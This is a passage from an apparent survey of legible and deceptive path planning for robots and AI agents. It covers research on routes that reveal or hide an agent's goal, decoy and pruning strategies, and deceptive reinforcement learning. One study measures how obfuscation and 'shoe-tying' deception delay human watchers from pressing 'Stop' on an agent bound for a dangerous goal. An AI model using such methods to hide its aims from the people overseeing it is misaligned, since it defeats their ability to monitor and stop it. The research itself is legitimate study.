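They tested the system on a simulated wheeled robot and scored its paths on scales set by the training data, where 0 was the worst example and 1 the best. In ambiguous scenes, it kept farther from the wrong goal than the unmodified model (0.64 against 0.42) but was less efficient (0.47 against 0.77). In clear scenes, it was more efficient than the unmodified model (0.85 against 0.61). Legibility Diffuser stayed even farther from the wrong goal in ambiguous scenes (0.85), but its efficiency there was only 0.02.

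Exaggerating only when the scene requires it seems sensible, and the system also ran on a real robot arm. But neither of these two studies included human observers, and distance from the wrong goal is only a rough measure of what an observer believes.

### Aiming at any belief

The legibility score can also maximise the probability of something other than a destination. In *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning*, Chandra, Li and colleagues (2023) choose a character's actions to give an audience any belief that a storyteller wants. Inverse inverse planning selects actions based on what an observer using inverse planning will conclude from them.

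Their main example is an animation in which a robot and a weak, slow-moving cube of cheese share a kitchen with a pink and a green floor tile. Each may want to reach one of the tiles, and the robot may also want to help or hinder the cheese. In one ordinary simulation of a helpful robot, the cheese reached the pink tile on its own while the robot went to the green one, so the robot looked indifferent. To show helpfulness, the program instead maximises the audience's belief that the robot is helping, summed over every moment of the animation. This is the legibility score with equal weights and "the robot is helping" in place of the goal. In the result, the robot pushes the cheese to its tile and steps back.

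For a plot twist, the program maximises the audience's belief that the robot is helping the cheese during the first half, then the belief that it is hindering the cheese during the second. The robot pushes the cheese to the pink tile, then keeps pushing until the cheese is trapped against a wall. For dramatic irony, the audience should see that the cheese wants the green tile, and that the robot would be helping if the cheese wanted the pink one.

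As in Dragan and Srinivasa's work, Chandra and colleagues' program could choose actions too odd for the audience to interpret as intended. Unlike a cap on cost, their approach changes the observer model, adding the hypothesis that a character is acting at random. The program then avoids animations that would make the audience believe this.

In one experiment, 98 people watched animations from both methods and judged how the robot was treating the cheese. They recognised helping 73% of the time with inverse inverse planning and 6% with ordinary planning. The figures for hindering were 62% and 29%, and there was no significant difference for indifference. A real robot would lose part of this advantage, because the program could choose where the characters started and which of the cheese's attempts to move succeeded, and a robot can't control such things.

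The intended belief can also be false. In a second experiment, a hopping figure pulled a light box uphill with movements that made the box seem heavy. When 35 participants compared this box with an equally light one, they judged it heavier in 95.7% of comparisons. When they compared it with a box that weighed five times as much, they still judged it heavier in 68.6% of comparisons.

### Legible robots in front of people

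Dragan and Srinivasa's first experiment tested whether their two scores matched the impressions of 432 people recruited online. The participants watched videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human arm reaching for one of two nearby objects. Some stopped the video when they knew the target. On a measure combining speed and accuracy, exaggerated movements averaged 6.75 and direct ones 5.73; random answers would have averaged about 2.5. The advantage was statistically significant but small, and weaker for the human arm than for the dot and HERB.

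Other participants knew the target, imagined how the dot, robot or person would reach for it, and rated how well the video matched what they had imagined. For the dot, the direct movement matched better than the exaggerated one. The researchers drew the same conclusion for the human arm, although the reported p-value, 0.28, doesn't support it and may be a misprint. For HERB, the direct movement was no more predictable than the exaggerated one. The researchers asked five more people what they expected of HERB, and each imagined a different movement. One thought that its large hand would knock over the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. The planner had assumed that everyone expected the direct path, so it used the wrong costs for this robot.

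The benefits were larger in a task where people had to act on what they inferred. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a robot arm that people steer with a joystick while it infers which object they want and helps them reach it. Users can't see what the robot has inferred, so they may keep steering when they could let go. The robot therefore moves in a way that reveals its inference.

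Because the user may change direction at any moment, the robot scores single actions instead of whole paths. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the action's probability for the inferred goal to its probability for the strongest rival goal. On the grid, if the inferred goal is L, a step left from S scores 2 and a step up scores 0. The robot multiplies this score by a weight and adds it to a measure of progress towards the goal.

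In a simulation with two goals in almost the same direction, 20 participants answered questions halfway through each trial. Without legible motion, they thought the robot had understood them in 38% of trials and correctly named the goal it had inferred in 54%, close to chance. Both figures rose to 96% with a medium legibility weight and 99% with a high one, but some participants found the high setting too assertive. Fifteen people also used a real robot arm to reach for one of two boxes 8 cm apart. With legible motion, they used the joystick 27% less, although each reach took 12% longer. Liu and colleagues did not test what happens when the robot is confident about the wrong goal. Legible motion would make the mistake easier to notice, but it might also make the robot push harder in the wrong direction.

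Pedestrians who meet a robot in a hallway care less about where it is going than about which side it will pass on. Goyal and colleagues had 45 people walk back and forth along a hallway 2 metres wide while a robot came towards them. Each person met five versions of the robot. One signalled its destination at the end of the hallway, and one signalled a randomly chosen passing side. Two adapted the passing side to the person's movements. "Dynamic passing side" took the side the person seemed less likely to choose, and "Social Momentum" exaggerated whichever side was emerging. The fifth only avoided collisions.

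The table shows how long the robot and the person had been settled on paths with comfortable clearance when they came closest to each other, what share of the avoidance the robot did, and how competent people found the robot on a scale from 1 to 9.

| What the robot signalled | Settled before closest point | Robot's share of avoidance | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive side (Social Momentum) | 1.63 s | 23% | 5.75 |
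| Adaptive side (dynamic passing side) | 1.16 s | 19% | 5.66 |
| Random side | 1.22 s | 18% | 5.05 |
| Nothing | 0.28 s | 14% | 5.05 |
| Destination | 0.08 s | 9% | 4.62 |

Signalling the destination did no better than signalling nothing. The robot was clearly going to the other end of the hallway, so heading straight there told people nothing new and often put it in their way. The adaptive versions did best, but they also made room for people, so some of their advantage may come from courtesy. The version that signalled a random side is a better test of signalling alone. It led to earlier agreement and smoother walking than no signal, but not to higher ratings of competence. When Goyal and colleagues asked people whether they could quickly tell where the robot wanted to go, the answers did not differ significantly between versions. Partly for this reason, the researchers added the timing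 measure afterwards, so the finding of earlier agreement needs to be confirmed in a new experiment.

Another 45 people walked the hallway while listening to a recording and answering questions about it on a phone. Encounters settled 2.35 seconds before the walker and robot were closest with Social Momentum, 1.78 seconds before with the dynamic passing side, and 0.81 seconds before with no signal. Walkers also changed speed less abruptly with Social Momentum than with no signal, but their ratings of the three robots did not differ. The researchers had predicted that legible motion would help distracted people more than attentive ones, but found no evidence of this.

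Their observer model represents inattention with a lower rationality parameter, k. On the grid, halving k from 1 to 0.5 lowers the legibility of the left-first route from 0.99 to 0.94 and of the up-first route from 0.69 to 0.65. The less attentive observer is less certain of the destination on both routes, but the advantage of going left first hardly changes.

A robot could also announce what it is about to do. Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, showed 210 people online videos of a four-legged robot and asked what it would do next. Participants were right about 14% of the time when the robot gave no signal, roughly the same as guessing among the six answers. Accuracy rose to 44% with body movements such as leaning or crouching, 58% with lights, 82% with speech and 88% with written text. Compared with no signal, participants were slightly less confident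 with body movements and much more confident with speech or text.

The robot's path was the same in every version of a scene, and nobody had optimised the body movements for legibility, so we can learn little from this comparison about well-chosen routes. It does suggest that words are a more reliable way to state a simple intention where people can hear or read them. But real streets are noisier than online videos, and not everyone there can see the robot's display or understand its language.

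## Choosing a route that hides the destination or suggests a false one

An agent that can predict what an observer will infer can also use that prediction to hide its goal. One way is to score routes by illegibility, which Yammanuru and colleagues define as 1 minus legibility. With equal weights, the left-first route to L has an illegibility of 0.01 and the up-first route 0.31. But illegibility is an average, so it does not show how far the agent still has to travel after the observer identifies its goal, and that distance may matter most to a convoy that fears an ambush.

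### Truthful and deceptive steps

Masters and Sardina call a step truthful if a naive observer then rates the true goal as more likely than any other, and deceptive otherwise. They judge a whole route by the magnitude, density and extent of its deception.

Magnitude is the strength of the deception at each step. For simulation, it is the probability of the most likely false goal minus the probability of the true one. For dissimulation, it is Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when every goal is equally likely. In column 4 of the grid, L and R are equally likely, so the simulation value is 0 and the entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two goals. In column 5, with k = 1, the false goal R leads by 0.76, and the entropy falls to 0.53 bits because the observer now favors R.

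Density is 1 divided by the number of truthful steps. Extent is how far the agent travels before reaching the last deceptive point, which is the last place on the route where the true goal is not the most likely one. Every step after that point is truthful.

Masters and Sardina measure extent by path completion, which is the lowest path cost from the start to the goal minus the lowest path cost from the last deceptive point to the goal. Counting the steps up to the last deceptive point would be a poor measure because an agent could postpone that point indefinitely by walking in circles. They compare a 512-step route that stops being deceptive 200 steps before the goal with a 213-step route that stops being deceptive 10 steps before it. The long route deceives the observer for more steps, but the short one gets the agent much closer to its goal while still deceptive.

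The table compares four routes to L, with k = 1. "One right first" takes one step right, climbs column 5 and goes left along the top row. "R first" goes right along the bottom row, climbs to R and comes back along the top row.

| Route to L | Cost | Deceptive steps | Truthful steps | Lowest probability of L | Illegibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left first | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.88 | 0.01 |
| Up first | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
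| One right first | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| R first | 18 | 14 | 4 | <0.01 | 0.74 |

The up-first route hides L for 6 of its 10 steps without lengthening the path. Going one column right first adds 2 steps and keeps the probability of L at 0.12 until the agent turns back. But all three deceptive routes have their last deceptive point in the same cell, at the top of column 4, so their path completion is the same (10 − 4 = 6). The detours make the observer more confident in R, but the agent still walks the last 4 steps with its goal exposed.

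Whether a detour is worth taking therefore depends on how the observer will use the belief. An observer who has to post a guard early would send it to R if the probability of L is 0.12. At 0.5, the observer has to guess and will be right half the time. But if the observer can wait, and 4 steps' notice is enough to intercept the agent, neither detour helps.

### How close to the goal a deception can last

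No route on this map can keep L hidden for longer than that. To see why, let a be the shortest distance from the start to the true goal, b the shortest distance from the start to the false goal, and c the shortest distance between the two goals. With equal priors, the observer rates the goals as equally likely wherever the agent has made equal progress towards both. At such a point, a − x = b − y, where x is the distance to the true goal and y is the distance to the false one.

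The closest such point to the true goal lies on a cheapest route between the two goals, where x + y = c. Anywhere else, x + y is larger than c, which makes x larger too. Replacing y with c − x gives a − x = b − c + x, and solving for x gives the radius:

```
radius = ( cost between the goals
           + cost from start to true goal
           − cost from start to false goal ) / 2
```

On the grid, this is (8 + 10 − 10) / 2 = 4. Masters and Sardina call it the radius of maximum probability, because the true goal must be the most likely one at every point inside it. If there are several false goals, the planner calculates the radius for each and uses the smallest. On some maps, no cell is at exactly the calculated distance, so the deception has to end slightly farther out.

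The true goal can also be the most likely one when the agent is outside the radius. The bottom left corner of the grid is 6 steps from L, but an observer who sees the agent there is more than 99% sure that its goal is L. The radius only sets a limit on the best route, and the agent still has to find a route that reaches this limit.

The radius depends on which false goals the observer considers. If the alternative to L is N, halfway up the left edge, the radius is (3 + 10 − 7) / 2 = 3. The left-first route then hides L for 7 steps, because those steps are also a shortest route to N. A wrong list of goals can therefore mislead a planner whether it wants to hide its destination or reveal it.

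With equal priors, the radius is the same for every value of k, so a planner doesn't need to know k. The radius can depend on k when the priors are unequal. If the observer starts 90% sure of R, the up-first route stays deceptive for one more step with k = 1, but with k = 2 the deception ends at the top of column 4, as before.

### Four ways to plan a deceptive route

Masters and Sardina propose four strategies that all lead the agent through a target cell at or just outside the radius, where the true goal is not yet the most likely one. On the grid, the target cell is at the top of column 4.

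- The decoy strategy takes a shortest route to the false goal and then a shortest route to the true one.
- The direct strategy takes a shortest route to the target cell and then to the true goal. It is the cheapest way through the target, but the agent may cross truthful cells before it gets there.
- The biased strategy also aims for the target, but the search program exaggerates the remaining distance from cells that are closer to the true goal than to the decoy. This pushes the route towards the decoy's side.
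- The pruned strategy removes every truthful cell from the map and then looks for a shortest route to the target among the cells that remain.

On the grid, the decoy strategy gives the 18-step route through R. The other strategies all give the up-first route, because column 4 is the only shortest route to the target and has no truthful cells. On maps with obstacles and more goals, these other strategies can give different routes from one another.

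The test used 50 problems on maps from computer games, each with three extra candidate goals placed at random. The researchers cut each route off at the radius and checked whether it was deceptive at six points along the rest. The table shows the mean cost of the full routes and the share that were deceptive at three of these points.

| Strategy | Mean cost | Deceptive at 10% | Deceptive at 50% | Deceptive at 99% |
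|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest route | 215.9 | 78% | 40% | 12% |
| Decoy | 375.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Direct | 245.2 | 92% | 76% | 74% |
| Biased | 245.6 | 90% | 72% | 70% |
| Pruned | 248.7 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The decoy and pruned routes were deceptive at all six points. This is unsurprising for the pruned routes, because the program had removed every cell where the observer would have been right, and the simulated observer in the test ranked goals in almost the same way. The more useful finding is that the pruned routes were only 15% longer than the shortest ones, while the decoy routes were 74% longer. Even the shortest routes were deceptive at the halfway point in 40% of the problems, so an agent that makes no effort to hide its goal may conceal it for some of the way.

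Pruning took about 700 times as long to compute as the direct strategy, because the program calculated the probabilities cell by cell during the search. An agent that often travels on the same map could calculate these probabilities once and reuse them.

The decoy strategy's perfect score depends on an observer who considers only the agent's position. Just after the agent leaves R, it is still close to R, so the formula still rates R as more likely. But as Masters and Sardina point out, a person who sees the agent walk through R without stopping will realise immediately that R is not the destination. On the grid, this would expose L for the last 8 steps instead of 4. The decoy route, which is the longest, would then hide L less well than the up-first route, which adds no extra steps.

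A later test by Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Single Real Goal, Magnitude-Based Deceptive Path-Planning*, supports this objection. They ran the four strategies against a recognition program that uses more of the agent's past movement. The decoy routes were the most deceptive at first, but the program switched to the true goal as soon as the agent left the decoy. Pruning did best overall.

Xu and colleagues also object that these strategies use a single false goal and cannot account for limits on time or fuel. Their planner gives each cell a deceptive magnitude and searches for the route with the highest total within a maximum length. The magnitude can measure simulation, dissimulation or a weighted mixture. In tests with two to five candidate goals, an equal mixture was more deceptive than pruning every time. Pure dissimulation was more deceptive than pruning only when there were more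 than three goals, probably because two or three goals leave the observer little to be uncertain about.

The total also grows with the route's length, so a planner with a generous limit adds loops, as the legible planner did when it had no penalty for length.

### When movement is uncertain

The strategies so far assume every move succeeds, but a delivery drone may drift in the wind, and a driver can't know how long a street will take. Such an agent needs a policy that specifies what to do wherever it ends up. Savas, Verginis and Topcu show how to calculate one in *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2021).

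Their observer expects the agent to balance low cost against randomness in its choices. A parameter α sets how much randomness the observer expects, so a high α corresponds to a low k. As with the short formula on the grid, the posterior depends only on the agent's starting and current positions, but the calculation accounts for every route to each goal instead of only the lowest-cost one.

The planner then gives every state a deception cost, which is higher when the observer is closer to the truth. For exaggeration, a form of simulation, this cost is 1 plus the probability of the true goal minus the probability of the most likely false goal. For ambiguity, it is the sum of the differences in probability between all pairs of goals. The agent chooses the policy with the lowest expected total cost among those most likely to reach the true goal.

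With only two goals, the cost for exaggeration is twice the probability of L. With the grid's posteriors for k = 1, each move costs 1 from a cell in column 4 and 0.24 from a cell in column 5. The up-first route totals 12.7. Swinging one column to the right reduces the total to 9.4, two columns to 8.4 and three columns to 8.3. Each extra column adds 2 steps, so nearly all the benefit comes from the first one or two.

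Comparing every possible policy would take too long, so Savas and colleagues use linear programming, a standard method for minimising a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums. The unknowns are the expected numbers of times the agent takes each action in each state. The main constraint is that the agent must leave a state as often as it enters it. Because the problem has this form, the program finds the best policy overall, whereas a method that improves a path bit by bit may get stuck with a mediocre one. A second program picks the shortest of the equally deceptive policies, since an agent could otherwise wander indefinitely through states that add nothing to the sum being minimised.

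The best route depends on how efficiently the observer expects the agent to move. If the observer expects near-perfect efficiency, the agent only has to leave the area covered by the shortest routes to its goal. An observer who expects less efficiency gives little weight to small deviations, so the agent has to go closer to the decoy. If the observer expects almost random movement, no route can mislead, and the planner chooses a shortest one. The grid has the same limit at k = 0, where L has a probability of 0.5 at every cell.

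Two experiments tested the exaggerated routes on people recruited online, who saw part of a route and guessed the destination. In the first, 320 people saw routes on a small map with obstacles and two goals. The linear-programming routes produced ten times as many wrong guesses as the shortest route, and twice as many as a method that starts with the shortest route and gradually bends it towards the decoy. The decoy strategy of Masters and Sardina also produced significantly more wrong guesses than either the shortest route or the bending method.

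In the second experiment, 240 people saw routes on a map with four goals. The decoy strategy always uses the false goal nearest the true one. On this map, that false goal was on the way to the true one, so the strategy gave the shortest route and misled few people. Linear programming did significantly better than the decoy strategy. It did no better than the bending method on people's first guesses, but fewer people named the true goal as their first or second choice.

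These results are better evidence than tests on simulated observers, but each experiment used only one map, and the researchers chose maps on which they expected a rival method to do badly. The size of the advantage may differ on other maps.

A last example uses the streets of Manhattan and real data on traffic speeds. The agent must have at least an 80% chance of arriving by a deadline. With a deadline of 30 minutes, it takes a shortest route because it has no time for deception. With 40 minutes, it crosses to the other side of the road network as if heading for the decoy, then turns towards its real destination.

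### Learning to be ambiguous

*Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* applies dissimulation to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards which actions work well. The agent first learns a Q-function for each candidate goal. This function estimates the total future reward from taking an action in a given state and then acting as well as possible. Subtracting the best action's value from the chosen action's value shows how much reward the choice gives up. On the grid, these differences sum to minus the number of wasted steps, so they lead to the same posteriors as the route formula with k = 1.

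Under the paper's ambiguity model, the agent considers only actions that make progress towards the true goal and picks the one that would leave the observer with the highest entropy. At S, a step up leaves 1 bit and a step left leaves 0.53 bits, while a step right makes no progress towards L. The agent therefore takes the up-first route, going up until it reaches the top row, where only a step left brings it closer to L.

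When a false goal no longer fits the agent's movements, the model drops it from the calculation. Without this rule, the agent zigzags as it tries to keep every goal plausible. The paper also tests an irrationality model, which gives some weight to moves that make no sense for any of the goals.

A simulated observer was tested on 40 path-planning maps and a set of Pacman games. When the agent was honest, the observer gave the true goal an average lead of 0.24 over its strongest rival. The lead fell to 0.16 with the ambiguity model and to about 0.01 with the strongest irrationality setting. But that setting sometimes made routes more than four times as long as necessary, and the ambiguity model's routes were shorter.

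The original path-planning tests gave the agent a complete model of the map. Lewis and Miller (2023), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains*, found that the ambiguity model does badly if the agent has to learn by moving around. The agent trains on honest trips to each goal, so it learns a lot about the cells on those routes and little about the cells between them, where a deceptive route is likely to go. Lewis and Miller instead had the agent act deceptively during training, which reduced the average route length from 1.6 to 1.1 times that of a shortest route.

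They also tested deception against a pirate who heads for the most likely goal and tries to get there before the agent. On grid maps, the pirate caught the honest agent in 64.5% of trials and the improved deceptive agent in 54.0%. An agent using the ambiguity model that had learned from honest trips was caught more often than the honest agent, in 79.5% of trials, because it wasted so many steps that the pirate could overtake it.

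Lewis and Miller had expected deception to help more than it did, and they identify two reasons for the small benefit. Sometimes a detour lowered the probability of the true goal, but that goal was still the most likely one, so the pirate kept heading toward it. In other cases, the false goal lay on the pirate's way to the true one. Suppose a pirate starts in the bottom right corner of the grid, 14 steps from L. If the agent makes the pirate believe the goal is R, the pirate climbs 6 steps to R and is then 8 steps from L, so the mistake adds no steps to the trip. A planner meant to delay a pursuer therefore has to consider where the pursuer will go as well as what the pursuer will believe.

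The ambiguity model also tends to repeat the same path. Cao, Xu and colleagues found in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026) that it loses its effect when the observer can learn from earlier trips.

### Hiding a goal without looking suspicious

People may also wonder whether an agent is trying to fool them. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* includes a trial in which 69 people were told that the agent might be hiding its destination. Each of them saw 38 partial routes, ending a quarter, half or three quarters of the way along, and estimated how likely each goal was.

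After a quarter of the route, people's answers were close to random, even when the agent was honest. On average, they rated one of the false goals as more likely than the true one, although the honest agent was taking the best route to its goal. The simulated observer never made this mistake. The researchers suggest that people expected a trick and discounted the goal the agent seemed to be heading for. People got better at recognising the destination as they saw more of an honest route, but deceptive routes still misled them on average after three quarters of the route.

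The suggested explanation is plausible, but the trial can't confirm it, because every participant received the warning. People are also worse than a program at judging which of several routes is shortest, and this alone could explain some of the early errors. A second group without the warning would have helped separate the two causes. If the researchers are right, an honest agent may need to do more than take an efficient route to convince a wary observer.

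Masters and colleagues asked more directly whether concealment looks suspicious. Thirty people watched videos of robots in a warehouse, robots in a hospital, and trucks and planes delivering chemicals. The agents' goals were either harmless, such as reaching a charging point, or dangerous, such as touching an MRI scanner. Participants knew that the agents were aware of being watched and that some might have bad intentions. They could press a "Suspicious" button and then a "Stop" button, or declare the agent safe.

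Three kinds of plan were meant to arouse suspicion. In obfuscation, the agent kept a dangerous goal about as likely as a safe one. In loitering, it went straight to the edge of the dangerous goal's radius and moved around there at random. In deception, it went halfway to the dangerous goal, walked purposefully to a random place and then headed for the goal again, repeating this until it was inside the radius. The researchers call this method "shoe-tying", after the film detective who stops to tie a shoelace while following someone. In two other plans, the agent took the best route to a safe or a dangerous goal.

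The table gives the share of trials in which people pressed "Suspicious" and averages for when they did so.

| Plan | Judged suspicious | Steps before suspicion | Steps from nearest dangerous goal | Steps from suspicion to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to a safe goal | 23% | 13.6 | 13.8 | 0.7 |
| Straight to a dangerous goal | 92% | 16.2 | 14.7 | 2.5 |
| Obfuscation | 85% | 23.9 | 11.3 | 2.6 |
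| Deception | 88% | 30.2 | 11.6 | 4.4 |
| Loitering | 87% | 22.3 | 14.6 | 8.2 |

Obfuscation and deception delayed suspicion. Deceptive agents took almost twice as many steps as openly dangerous ones before anyone pressed the button. This is partly because their routes were longer, so distance from the goal is a fairer comparison. Agents that used obfuscation or deception got about 3 steps closer to a dangerous goal before people became suspicious, a statistically significant difference. But people still judged them suspicious in more than 80% of trials.

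A route can therefore hide an agent's goal and still make people suspect that the agent is hiding something. This is clearest for loitering, where people waited about 8 steps between becoming suspicious and stopping the agent, significantly longer than for the other plans that led to danger. They seem to have felt that something was wrong well before they were sure what it was.

The simple route formula doesn't account for this reaction, because the wasted steps that may make a person suspicious cancel out. A planner could account for them by adding the catch-all hypothesis of Sreedharan and colleagues and trying to keep its probability low. It would then favour routes such as going up first, which hides L without wasting a step, over loops and visits to a decoy.

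The study shows less clearly how much suspicion the concealment itself caused. All three suspicious plans involved a dangerous goal, and people were just as quick to report agents that went straight to a dangerous goal. The study had no plan in which an agent took a roundabout or ambiguous route to a safe goal, such as a robot wandering around the hospital on its way to a charging point. If people had also reported that robot, it would have been much stronger evidence that they were reacting to the route and not to the danger.

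## Planning when the observer sees only part of the route

The planners so far assume that the observer sees every step. A real observer may have only one camera, or a shelf blocking its view, and has to guess what the agent did out of sight. An agent that knows where the observer can't see can choose which of its actions the observer sees.

Suppose the observer sees only row 3 of the grid. Every route to L or R crosses that row, and the observer then learns the agent's column but not how it got there. The position-only formula doesn't use the earlier path, so the crossing column determines what the observer infers. For each column, the table gives the posterior probability of L with k = 1 and the length of the shortest route to L through that column.

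| Column where the agent crosses row 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior of L | >0.99 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Steps to L | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 12 | 14 |

An agent that wants to be understood can cross in column 0, and one that wants to hide can cross in column 4. Neither needs an extra step. When the observer could see the whole grid, no route could hide L for the last 4 steps. That limit no longer applies, because an agent that crosses in column 4 is out of sight as soon as it leaves row 3 and can then turn towards L.

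Crossing in column 5 suggests R and makes the route 2 steps longer. The deception may not last, because R is 6 steps from that cell and L is 8. An observer who hears when a journey ends, but not where, would begin to doubt R after 6 steps without news.

Not seeing the agent can also be evidence of its goal. Suppose a camera covers only columns 5 to 8 of row 3, and the observer expects the agent to take any of the shortest routes to its goal with equal probability. None of the 210 shortest routes to L enters the camera's view, and only 15 of the 210 to R avoid it. If 7 steps go by without a sighting, the posterior probability of L is 0.93.

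### Who knows what

*A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity* (Miura and Zilberstein, 2021) turns an MDP into an observer-aware MDP by adding a set of types, such as the goals L and R, and a function B. This function gives the observer's belief b about the type after any history of states and actions. The reward becomes R(s, a, b), so it depends on the observer's belief as well as the state s and action a.

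Changing the reward can make the agent reveal or conceal its goal. For legibility, the reward can be the negative distance between the observer's belief and the ideal belief, which puts all the probability on the true goal. On the grid, this distance is 0.71 when L's posterior is 0.5 and 0.17 when it is 0.88. For dissimulation, the reward can be the entropy of the belief. But an agent rewarded only for entropy could stand still forever, so the reward also has to include the cost of the task.

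In one of Miura and Zilberstein's examples, a robot stacks lettered blocks to spell either ARMS or RAMS. The most efficient plan for each word starts by unstacking the S, so the observer can't tell from this step which word the robot is building. A legible robot whose goal is ARMS starts by putting the R on the A, because RAMS would then take more work to build. The type can also be an ability. If the observer doubts that the robot can handle the oddly shaped R, the robot can show that it can by picking the R up and putting it down again.

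The framework is a simplified version of the interactive POMDP, a more general model in which agents reason about each other's beliefs. Miura and Zilberstein simplify it by assuming that the observer only watches, that the agent knows how the observer reasons, that both see the full state, that the observer also sees the agent's actions, and that the reward depends only on the state, the action and the observer's belief. Other researchers drop some of these assumptions. In *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025), for example, the observer has only noisy views of the agent and acts to find out the agent's goal as early as possible.

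Lepers and colleagues still assume a passive observer, but it no longer sees everything. In their partially observable version, each move produces an observation, and O(a, s′, o) is the probability of observation o when action a leads to state s′. For example, if only row 3 is visible, the observation is the agent's cell when the agent is in that row and "nothing" otherwise. A target variable replaces the type and can change during the journey, so the observer may also be trying to predict the agent's next move.

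The agent still sees everything, including each observation the observer receives, so it can track the observer's belief exactly. This assumption is realistic for a fixed camera that never fails, since the agent can work out which cells are in view. It is less realistic when the camera detects the agent only some of the time, because the agent would then have to know whether the camera had detected it.

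### Updating a belief from incomplete evidence

The observer is now uncertain about where the agent is as well as where it is going, so a state has to include both the cell and the goal. After each observation o, the observer updates its belief in every possible new state s′:

```
new belief in s′ ∝ sum over all s and a of
    [ old belief in s × P(a | s) × T(s, a, s′) × O(a, s′, o) ]
```

P(a | s) is the softmax probability that an agent in state s takes action a. The observer starts with every state it thought possible, uses these probabilities to predict the next states, and gives more weight to those that fit the observation. Statisticians call this filtering. The posterior of L is the observer's total belief in the states where the goal is L.

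On the grid with row 3 visible, the observer's belief first spreads over the hidden cells below that row, once for each goal. A sighting in column 3 leaves only two possible states, in which the agent is in (3,3) and bound for either L or R. If we ignore the softmax denominators, every hidden route to that cell favours L by the same factor, so the observer assigns L a probability of 0.88 without knowing which route the agent took.

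Lepers and colleagues keep track of the observer's belief during planning by treating the pair of state and belief, (s, b), as a single state. The next pair depends only on the current pair, the action and chance, so the problem is an ordinary MDP again. Two agents in cell (3,4) are in different pairs if one crossed row 3 in column 3 and the other crossed it in column 4 and then turned left. There are infinitely many possible beliefs, but only finitely many pairs can follow from any given pair.

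### Why the problem is hard to solve

A partially observable MDP (POMDP) is the standard model of an agent that cannot see the full state and keeps a belief about it. POMDP solvers rely on a property that observer-aware problems lack. In a POMDP, the belief is the agent's own, and the reward for an action is an average over the states the agent thinks possible. For a limited number of steps, the best achievable value plotted against the belief is therefore a convex surface made of flat pieces, and the solver only has to store those pieces.

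In an observer-aware MDP, the belief is the observer's, and the reward can be a distance, which is not an average of this kind. The value surface may then curve or even jump between neighbouring beliefs, so the value at one belief may not predict the value at the next well. Lepers and colleagues adapt a POMDP program called HSVI to store a separate value for each pair it visits. The adapted program keeps upper and lower bounds on each value and explores where the gap between them matters most.

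Miura and Zilberstein also prove that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether any policy can achieve a given expected reward within a given number of steps. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, though the time may grow much faster. PSPACE-complete problems are among the hardest in the class, and no known method solves them quickly in every case.

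The result requires that the observer update its belief by Bayes' rule, that the number of steps be at most polynomial in the size of the problem, and that the reward be computable in polynomial memory. Lepers and colleagues show that the same result holds under partial observability, so limiting what the observer sees does not put the problem in a harder complexity class.

Miura and Zilberstein prove that the problem is this hard by using the observer's belief to store information. They take a logical formula in which the agent sets some variables to true or false and the others are set at random. Each variable has its own type, and setting the variable to false reduces the observer's belief in that type to zero. The final belief records every setting, and the reward is 1 if those settings make the formula true. Deciding whether the agent can always make the formula true is a well-known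 PSPACE-complete problem.

In practice, good approximations are often possible. In Miura and Zilberstein's tests, an exact search failed on some maze and driving problems within 60 minutes and 2 gigabytes of memory. A method based on random simulations found a better plan than the cost-optimal one in every problem except one, where the cost-optimal plan was already the best. *Approximation Algorithms for Observer Aware MDPs* (Miura, Buffet and Zilberstein, 2024) simplifies the problem by allowing only beliefs that lie on a regular grid.

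### Mazes with a few visible cells

Lepers and colleagues tested their method in mazes where the observer sees only a few cells. The legibility maze is an open space with three possible goals and a single visible row of cells. The legibility score subtracts a small penalty for each move and another for the distance between the observer's belief and the truth, so it is negative, and values closer to zero are better. The other tasks use different scores, so numbers are comparable only within a row of the table.

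| Task | Observer-aware plan | Cost-optimal plan |
|---|---|---|
| Legibility, left goal | −3.59 | −4.12 |
| Legibility, middle goal | −3.10 | −3.56 |
| Legibility, half of sightings succeed | −3.02 | −3.26 |
| Explicability | −1.05 | −1.51 |
| Predicting the next action | −1.61 | −3.41 |
| Predicting the next position | −2.46 | −8.40 |

For the left goal, the agent went to the leftmost visible cell and returned to it several times before taking a hidden path to the goal. If it had gone straight up to the visible row, appearing there would have made the middle goal slightly more likely. The observer would have expected an agent with another goal to move along the visible row, so each time the agent disappeared instead, the left goal became more likely.

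The same thing can happen on the grid. In column 0, an agent heading for R has two good moves, up and right, while an agent heading for L has only one. If the agent steps out of row 3 and straight back into the same cell, the full softmax with k = 1 multiplies the odds of L by 2.8, while the position-only formula would leave them unchanged.

People may well read these returns differently from the simulated observer, because a robot that keeps stepping in and out of view looks lost. Lepers and colleagues tested their plans only on that observer, which the planner also used. A reward for explicability might discourage the returns. In the same maze, the agent with this reward went directly to a visible cell that suited all three goals and then to its own goal, so it looked purposeful but did not reveal where it was going.

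The returns also depended on the distance still to travel. In a smaller maze, the goal was so close to the visible row that the agent went straight to the goal, since the observer's remaining doubt would count against it for only one more step. The agent also used its absence as a signal. Lepers and colleagues point out that it avoided a cell where the observer would have expected to see it if it were going to the middle goal.

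Another maze had two paths to the left goal, and the longer one had more visible cells. The agent took the shorter path when sightings always succeeded, but when they succeeded half the time it took the longer one, where it had a better chance of being seen without waiting. On the grid, an agent that goes left first crosses row 3 in a single cell, so if half of all sightings fail, the observer has a 50% chance of missing it. If the agent instead climbs to row 3, walks left along that row and then climbs to L, it passes through four visible cells to the left of column 4. The chance of at least one sighting there is 94%, and the route still takes 10 steps.

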